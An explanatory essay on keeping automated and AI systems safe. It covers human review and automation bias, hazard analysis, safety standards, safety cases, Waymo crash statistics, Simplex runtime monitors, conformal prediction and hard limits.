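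The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun to use AI for some examinations. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4 per cent of the time (226 of 795) in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and 22.4 per cent of the time (145 of 648) in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

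The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or work without it, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many of the examinations in the study as before, on somewhat different patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for every difference.

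One result suggests that the patients or the workload affected the detection rate. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. In randomised trials, such software raises detection by about 8 percentage points. Either the doctors' own detection rate had fallen by more than the software added, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

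Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have concentrated less on the days without AI. A Norwegian trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, supports that explanation. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before and 36.3 per cent afterwards. Neither change was statistically significant.

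Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. But each Norwegian doctor used AI for only 69 to 312 examinations. The trial also doesn't test Bainbridge's larger worry about people who never learn to work without the machine, which would take years to test.

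### When people and machines do better together

Experiments in which the machine is often wrong can't show whether reviewers do more good than harm overall, because real systems are usually right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

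Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

If the errors were independent, the person, the AI or both would be right about 95 per cent of the birds (1 − 0.27 × 0.19) and 88 per cent of the hotel reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45). People who always knew whether to trust themselves or the AI would have achieved those scores, far above the AI's own. The participants came close with the birds. With the hotel reviews, they overruled the AI too often when it was right or followed it too often when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

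Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In one trial that Sánchez describes, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent on difficult written cases, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

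As models improve, reviewers will outperform them at fewer tasks, and a person with the final say will more often lower the average score. This is a serious argument against reviewing every decision. But an average score gives a fatal mistake the same weight as a trivial one, and few of these experiments included manipulated records. A doctor who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if they catch the rare dangerous dose.

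People can also contribute something the model lacks. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people did better with a model than they had alone, even on questions the model could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

Dividing the work between people and AI is a promising way to combine them. In the *AutoAnalysis* review, results were better when they handled different parts of a task, though the experiments also differed in other ways. The strongest practical example is a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, reported by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, AI marked suspicious areas and assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists. In the other, two radiologists normally read each mammogram without AI.

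Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women). The radiologists had about 44 per cent less reading to do, but at least one of them still read each mammogram, which kept them in practice. The trial shows that people can work well with AI when the division of labour suits them, but it had no group with AI alone, so it doesn't show that the combination is better than the AI.

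Sánchez suggests that such systems help because a radiologist can quickly check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a complete diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. Consistent with this, *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with solving the problem, but can otherwise increase it. Feedback may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that human–AI combinations tended to beat both people and AI alone when people received explanations and learned whether their decisions had been right. When people received explanations but no feedback, the combinations tended to do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

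### Designing the review

A doctor who records a decision before seeing the software's answer can't have copied it. *Trusting the Tool* reports that this order reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't always improve the final decision. In the randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate*, doctors who saw an AI system's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. The trial measured overall accuracy, so judging first could still help in cases where the AI is wrong.

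People can also abandon a good first judgement. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before and after seeing AI output. Some had a good reason to change their rating, because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

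Judging every case from scratch takes much of the time that automation was meant to save, so a hospital might require it for a random tenth of cases. Those cases would also show how often doctors independently agree with the software. If doctors see the software's answer first, as they may have for the Utah agreement rates, a high rate can mean either that the software is good or that the doctors approve whatever it recommends.

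The operator can tell these apart by adding cases with known errors to the reviewer's queue and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a doctor catches 40 of 50, the doctor's true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent. The operator has to remove the test cases before they reach a pharmacy. The tests should also include difficult cases where the software is right, because otherwise a doctor could get a perfect score by rejecting anything unusual. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate would destroy the trust of the people monitoring it. Telling reviewers that the queue contains tests, and identifying each test after they have decided it, should reduce that problem. It also gives reviewers feedback they otherwise lack.

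Tests with inserted errors could help set a limit on caseload. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) describes automation bias as most dangerous when reviewers are short of time, whereas *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that its effect may depend on the task. Reading time sets an upper limit. If reading a patient's original record takes four minutes, a doctor can review at most 120 renewals in eight hours, and one who approves 400 can't have read most of the records. Below that limit, an operator could raise the caseload gradually and stop when reviewers begin to miss more of the inserted errors.

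Dratsch told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that showing the probability of each output and making users feel accountable for their decisions could also reduce automation bias. Displaying a probability helps only if it is reliable, and it often isn't in unfamiliar cases. Accountability can increase the bias if reviewers have to justify every disagreement but never an approval. Requiring a short reason for a sample of approvals would make the two choices more equal in effort.

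Finally, reviewers need the power to stop the system. If the software keeps making the same mistake with a blood thinner, someone has to halt all renewals of that drug until engineers find the cause. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. Most renewals would meet that condition, since patients could go to a doctor instead. A needless halt would still inconvenience thousands of people, but managers who punish reviewers for needless halts will also discourage necessary ones, because reviewers rarely know at the time whether a halt is necessary.

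## Finding hazards and measuring safety before release

Because reviewers miss so many errors, engineers try to find hazards before they release a system. They can reason about what might go wrong, which sometimes reveals dangers that have never occurred, or they can run the system many times and count its failures. Counting gives good estimates of how often common failures happen, but rare failures take an enormous number of tests to measure.

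### Failure mode analysis and STPA

In failure mode and effects analysis, which the American military adopted in the late 1940s, engineers list every part of a system, each way it can fail and what would happen if it did. Many teams then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for likelihood and for how hard it is to detect, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A blocked tube in an insulin pump might score 7 × 4 × 3 = 84.

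Multiplying the scores can be misleading. A fatal failure that is very rare and fairly easy to detect scores 10 × 1 × 3 = 30, less than a nuisance that scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The analysis also usually considers one failure at a time and assumes that something breaks. In the Tempe crash, the radar and laser scanner detected Elaine Herzberg and the software did what it was programmed to do, so a list of broken parts would not have included the cause.

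Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to prevent accidents like this. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to omit it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for what could cause a controller to act unsafely, such as missing feedback or a wrong estimate of the situation. Engineers who asked when Uber's car might brake too late would find the one-second delay.

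### An automated insulin pump

An automated insulin pump has a sensor under the skin that estimates the patient's glucose every few minutes, software that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers it. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, while too little over many hours can make the blood dangerously acidic. A short STPA table for the command "deliver insulin" might look like this:

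| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No insulin while glucose is rising | Fault: a worn sensor reads too low | Ask for a finger-prick test when readings look implausible |
| Insulin while glucose is already low | Falsified reading: someone sends the pump a false high value | Accept readings only from the paired sensor, and cap the hourly dose |
| Full meal dose long after the meal | Nothing broken: the patient entered the meal late | Reduce the dose as time passes |
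| Raised dose continues after glucose has fallen | Nothing broken: the sensor lags behind the blood | End the increase unless new readings support it |

Failure mode analysis would probably find the worn sensor. It could easily miss the other three, because no part of the pump fails in them.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 points and the software aims for 110. The patient's glucose is 120, but the pump receives a false reading of 300. The software calculates a dose of (300 − 110) / 50 = 3.8 units, enough to lower glucose by 190 points, which would be catastrophic for a patient at 120. With a cap of 1 unit an hour, the patient's glucose would fall to about 70, the edge of the low range, after an hour of false readings, which leaves time for an alarm and a finger-prick test.

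The cap works just as well if the false reading comes from a faulty sensor. But it slows treatment, since a patient whose glucose really is 300 would wait almost four hours for the full dose. A few hours of high glucose usually do much less harm than one severe low, so most patients would be better off with the cap.

STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and its results depend on whether the engineers thought of every command and cause. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) write in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that it can also produce more scenarios than anyone can test, few of them rare cases at the edge of the system's domain. They use one language model to propose such cases and a second to criticise them, then run the improved versions in a simulator. The results determine whether the first model next proposes similar cases or new ones. Their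 method found more hazards than the methods they compared it with, but a simulated hazard is useful only if the simulator resembles the real world closely enough.

### What the standards add

Carmakers follow several standards, and a car approaching a closed lane illustrates what each one covers. If a camera fails on the way, the hazard falls under ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and whether the driver could still prevent that harm. A higher rating requires more rigorous development. A driverless car has nobody on board to prevent harm, which raises the ratings.

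If the camera works but the software doesn't recognise the cones, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. The standard divides scenarios into known and unknown, and into safe and unsafe. Engineers test the known unsafe scenarios to show that the car now handles them, and search for unknown ones with simulations and road tests. They then reduce the remaining risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth, as Hodge and colleagues explain. Nobody can count the unknown scenarios, so it is hard to decide when to stop searching. Even after engineers find a scenario, the car may still handle it badly, as Waymo's repeated trouble with closed lanes shows.

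ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It would require the carmaker to look for gaps in the training data, such as too few examples of closed lanes at night, and to test how well the model performs on cases unlike those it was trained on. Hodge and colleagues point out that the specification sets out what developers must achieve but not how to verify that they have achieved it.

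UL 4600, a safety standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard lists what the argument has to cover, from road users' behaviour to maintenance, but doesn't set a minimum number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

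### Safety cases

A safety case breaks one large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them directly. For a system that renews prescriptions, a much simplified version might be:

- **Main claim:** renewing the listed drugs with this system creates no unreasonable risk to patients.
  - The system can't issue a drug or dose that no doctor prescribed. *Evidence:* the design of the fixed rules, and tests of the code.
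  - It refers patients whose condition has changed. *Evidence:* a trial in which doctors judged the same patients without seeing the system's decision.
  - Outsiders can't make it issue a harmful renewal. *Evidence:* attempts by independent testers.
  - The operator finds and corrects the remaining errors. *Evidence:* the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers caught.

The developer also has to explain why the smaller claims are enough to establish the main one. In this example they are not enough, because a patient could receive the same drug from two clinics, each with a valid prescription. Reviewers call such an objection a defeater, and the developer has to answer it with a new safeguard, new evidence or a narrower claim.

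Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and they usually work for the company that wants to release it. For example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed that a type of aircraft with such a long record must be safe anyway.

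The objection is strong when a company writes and approves its own safety case. A developer can reduce the problem by paying a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, and by stating in advance which test results would disprove each claim. Unlike a general assurance of safety, a written argument also lets investigators check later which assumption was wrong.

### The rule of three

Much of the evidence in a safety case consists of tests without a failure. Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5 per cent:

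(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a prescription system completes 3,000 trial renewals without a harmful error, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 100,000 renewals would contain about 100 harmful errors.

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car's rate is no higher, a developer needs about 3 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death would raise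 the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the driverless rate were as high as the human one, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't prove a car safe before its release. Developers change their software far more often than every twelve years, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about a new one. Testing for less severe outcomes takes much less driving. The reported injury rate was 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car matches it. But this uses injuries as a proxy for deaths, and a car that avoided minor collisions while making the worst ones more likely would look safer than it was.

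Language-model agents add another difficulty because the same test can give different results each time. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) list this among five ways in which agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing in *Beyond Component Testing*. If an agent handles a scenario correctly once, its failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as 95 per cent by the same calculation. It would have to succeed 59 times in a row to bring that upper limit below 5 per cent.

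### Why these figures don't cover attackers

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will handle in use, but attackers choose their cases. If one input in 10 million causes a failure, a million random tests have a 90 per cent chance of missing it, yet an attacker who has found that input can submit it repeatedly.

More random testing would hardly help, so engineers measure security by how much effort it takes to break a system. If skilled testers spend 200 hours on a system and find nothing, people with similar skills would probably need a long time to break it, but somebody with better tools or inside knowledge might need only an afternoon. A design that makes the harmful action impossible is better evidence of safety, because its protection doesn't depend on who is attacking.

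Carmakers follow one standard for cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434, and the standards described above for safety. Treating the two separately can miss problems, because a defence against attackers can create a safety hazard. For example, an insulin pump that rejects every reading it can't authenticate is safe from forged values, but it also stops adjusting doses when the link to the genuine sensor fails. A safety team might never test for this failure if the security team counts rejecting the readings as a success. STPA can cover both safety and security because it starts with the unsafe action and then looks for every cause, hostile or not. Young and Leveson proposed using it this way in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014).

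### Waymo's crash rates

Once a system is in use, its operator can compare its real outcomes with those of people doing the same task. Waymo publishes the largest comparison of this kind for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
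|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are calculated as if Waymo's crashes were random events at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution) and the human rate were known exactly, so they account for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. More miles would narrow the intervals but would not correct a poor benchmark. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that the result depends on matching the places and driving conditions being compared.

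The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, but 88 front-to-rear crashes, compared with an expected 169. These counts include crashes that the other driver caused.

One criticism of the comparison is that Waymo has to report every crash in which somebody alleges an injury, while many human drivers never call the police. To correct for this, Waymo raises the human injury rate by assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported, a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 696, but the reduction would still be 74 per cent, compared with 82 per cent with it.

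Critics also object to comparing Waymo with the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, accepts that computers won't drive drunk but argues that we don't yet know whether their cars are safer. The average is the right benchmark for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary trips, but it is too lenient for judging whether a car drives as well as a person should. Even drivers who crashed a quarter as often as the average, though, would have had about 256 injury crashes and 14 or 15 serious ones over the same distance, still more than Waymo had. Waymo's cars being newer doesn't explain the gap either. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90 per cent fewer than recent models.

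Waymo carries out the comparison itself. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that the crash data are public, though it quotes a journalist who agrees that outside evaluators would be better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has since done an outside evaluation of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate records and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer such crashes than for human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's own.

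The institute's results also varied between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. Other robotaxi companies can't be studied this way, because companies don't have to publish their mileage and only Waymo does.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets is therefore strong. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so the evidence doesn't address California's concern about closed freeway lanes. Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and uses a national death rate that includes rural roads and freeways.

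### The child struck in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. She had got out of a car in a queue and run across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had minor injuries.

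Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 miles per hour before hitting her. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. The difference matters because a pedestrian's risk of serious injury rises steeply with speed.

But the model assumes that the imaginary driver approaches at the same speed as the Waymo, so it tests how well the car reacted, not whether it should have been going more slowly. As Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains, driverless-car safety researcher Phil Koopman argues that the car should be compared with a "careful and competent" driver who adapts to the surroundings. Such a driver might have slowed for a line of cars letting out children.

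Driving slightly slower could have prevented the collision. Braking equally hard over the same distance takes a fixed amount off the square of a car's speed. For the Waymo, that amount was at least 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 miles per hour, the limit 40 feet earlier, the square of the speed is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached her. The approach speed therefore deserves as much attention as the reaction, though this doesn't prove that 17 was careless, since many people would have driven at least as fast.

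The National Transportation Safety Board is still investigating the cause. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), is examining whether the car drove cautiously enough given the school, the time of day and the children nearby.

Waymo's statistics can't settle that question because they cover all streets at all hours. They show 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, but Waymo's cars could achieve that and still drive too fast past schools at drop-off time. Settling it would require the number of trips through school zones at that time, the injuries on those trips and the same figures for human drivers. NHTSA asked how often the cars had passed through school zones, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

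Investigators can't work out a rate from a single crash either. If Waymo's cars had passed schools at drop-off a million times and injured one child, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 40 million to 1 in 180,000. But investigators can replay the car's data to learn how the crash happened, find out what speed the software classed as safe and why, and check whether the same rule applies outside every other school. If a safety case included the claim that the car always slows down enough to stop for a child who steps out between parked cars, this crash would disprove it.

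A single incident can also suggest that others have happened. In 2025 NHTSA investigated a Waymo car that had driven past a stopped school bus. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that similar earlier incidents were very likely. This was sensible, because a regulator is unlikely to hear about something that has happened only once. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta another six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

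## Limits, fallbacks and stop controls

Testing before release can't find every dangerous case, so engineers also limit how much harm a system can do when it is wrong, whatever the cause.

### The Simplex arrangement

Nobody can yet prove that a large neural network will always drive a car safely, but engineers can prove a lot about a small program that only brakes. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, lets the network drive for as long as the small program could still prevent a crash. It has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a verified fallback controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. Many times a second, the system goes through these steps:

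1. The capable controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the system would be in at the next check.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the monitor lets the action through.
4. If not, the monitor blocks the action and the fallback takes over.
5. Once the system is safe and stable again, the monitor can hand control back, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

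Suppose a car is approaching a stopped truck at 20 metres per second. Its fallback brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the car travels 4 metres during the delay and 28.6 while braking, or 32.6 in all. The monitor checks ten times a second, so the car covers 2 metres between checks. At 35 metres from the truck, the network's output is to keep the same speed. That would leave 33 metres at the next check, which is enough to stop, so the monitor allows it. At 33 metres, keeping the same speed would leave only 31, so the fallback takes over immediately and the car stops about 40 centimetres from the truck. A real design would have a larger margin.

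The monitor must check that the car can be kept safe, as well as that it is safe now. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback, starting from there, can keep the system in recoverable states from then on.

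The proof of safety covers only the monitor and the fallback, so developers can replace the network without repeating the proof. The monitor doesn't always have to switch to the fallback. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish switching from shielding, in which the monitor rejects or modifies a single action. A broker's monitor might block one oversized order but leave the trading program running. If the price data stopped arriving, the monitor might switch to a program that only cancels orders.

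The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement on its F-16 fighters, with the pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### What the guarantee assumes

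The system has to start in a recoverable state, and the engineers need to know what the fallback can do. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car in the example hits the truck at 13 metres per second. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of the recoverable region as the main constraint on safe switching. The monitor interrupts too often if engineers underestimate this region and acts too late if they overestimate it.

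The monitor and the fallback also have to run correctly in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if an operating system fault crashes either of them. That is a good reason to run them on a separate computer from the network.

The monitor needs accurate data as well. If a sensor overstates the distance by 10 metres, the fallback starts braking at 23 metres and the car hits the truck at nearly 12 metres per second. If the perception software leaves a pedestrian off its list of objects, a monitor that relies on the list can work perfectly and still let the car hit the pedestrian.

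Engineers can add a margin for ordinary measurement errors because they know roughly how large those are, but an attacker can choose the error. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proved for systems such as mobile phone networks that an attacker who controls enough of the measurements can make a safe and an unsafe situation look identical. Any monitor that relies on those measurements, however good its software, must then either interrupt some safe operation or miss some real danger.

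Independent measurements help a monitor cope much better with corrupted data. In the network Al-Eryani analysed, three measurements that the attacker couldn't influence raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six. But an attacker may not need false data. A phone that creates a heavy load and reports it truthfully passes every authenticity check. An attacker who can push the system close to its limit can trigger the fallback at will, so the fallback has to be acceptable even if someone triggers it repeatedly.

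Needless interventions also make people switch a monitor off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The designers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, then used the results to make the system act only after an alert pilot would have pulled up. One pilot said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

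### Declining to decide

Some systems fall back on leaving the decision to a person. In selective prediction, a model decides only cases where its confidence is above a threshold. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 renewals, and 120 of them are among the 1,000 cases with the lowest confidence. If it passes those 1,000 to doctors, it makes 80 errors in the other 9,000, and its error rate falls from 2 to 0.9 per cent. If its confidence scores were unrelated to its errors, the 1,000 cases would contain only about 20 errors, and the rate would stay at about 2 per cent.

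Conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee. The system produces a set of possible answers, and the true answer is in the set with probability at least 1 − α, where the operator chooses α. Suppose a clinic wants 90 per cent (α = 0.1). It has records of 99 patients whom the developers did not use in training, and doctors have established whether each patient's drug was still suitable. For each patient, the clinic calculates a score:

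1 − the probability the model gave to the true answer.

A high score means a bad prediction. The clinic sorts the scores from low to high and takes the 90th, say 0.7, as its threshold. For a new patient, the set contains every answer that scores 0.7 or less, meaning every answer the model considers at least 30 per cent likely. If the model gives "suitable" 95 per cent, that is the only answer in the set and the system can renew the prescription. If it gives "suitable" 60 per cent, both answers are in the set and the case goes to a doctor. With a threshold below 0.5, a set can also be empty, which is another reason for the system to decline to decide. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of set to predict deaths in hospital.

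*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives a short proof. If the new patient and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. With n past cases, the clinic takes the score in place (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an upper bound as well: if there are no ties, the probability is below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), here 91 per cent. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the sets become larger.

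But the guarantee is an average over all patients, not just those whose cases the system decides by itself. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get a set with both answers. Those sets can't be wrong, so all of the roughly 100 errors are among the other 500 patients. About a fifth of the automatic decisions are therefore wrong, not the tenth that a clinic might expect from the 90 per cent guarantee.

Like average accuracy, the guarantee can hide failures in one group. If 10 per cent of patients take an unsuitable drug, the sets might contain the true answer for only 27 per cent of them but for 97 per cent of everyone else, which gives 90 per cent overall. If the share of such patients then doubles, the overall figure drops to 83 per cent, although the rate within each group is the same. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated this problem by changing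 how often each diagnosis occurred in its test data.

### When the conformal guarantee fails

Under distribution shift, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the old ones, so the proof doesn't apply. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict kidney disease, using sets meant to contain the true answer 90 per cent of the time. The sets contained it 97 per cent of the time for patients from the original data, but only 22 to 25 per cent of the time for patients from another database. Two of the models still gave a single answer for nearly every patient, so a clinic that acted on single answers would have been wrong about three times in four.

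The size of the failure is hard to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply chain tasks during the first months of the pandemic. In some, the share of sets that contained the true answer hardly changed, while in others it dropped by more than 70 per cent. Standard methods of detecting shift raised an alarm for all eight, but the strength of the alarm barely predicted the size of the drop. Operators get better evidence by checking the sets against recent cases with known outcomes, though a clinic may wait months for those outcomes.

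Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) explain in *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* that manipulated inputs also break the guarantee, often greatly reducing coverage. Their method restores the guarantee against changes up to a fixed size. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, instead set the threshold with deliberately altered examples and kept coverage close to the target over a range of attack strengths. In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024), strong attacks on ordinary image classifiers made the sets grow to include almost every possible label, so they were useless even when correct. An attacker who can do this to a hospital's system can send every case to the doctors, but can't make the system act wrongly.

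### Hard limits

Hard limits, such as the insulin pump's hourly cap, are fixed rules outside the model, so they apply however confident the model is. A speed cap also makes other safeguards more effective, because halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to a quarter, from 29 metres to 7 in the earlier example.

Engineers have to decide what happens when a proposal exceeds the limit. Code can reduce it to the limit, which suits an insulin pump, since a patient with high glucose needs some insulin. For a share order, it is usually better to reject the order entirely. If someone enters an order to sell 1,000,000 shares instead of 10,000 and the limit is 50,000, the reduced order would still sell five times the intended number.

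A single limit rarely suits everyone. Four grams of paracetamol a day is the usual limit for an adult but would poison a small child. A hospital can set the limit by age and weight, but then it protects patients only if those records are right. Limiting each action also doesn't cap the total, since a program can send thousands of orders that are each small enough to pass.

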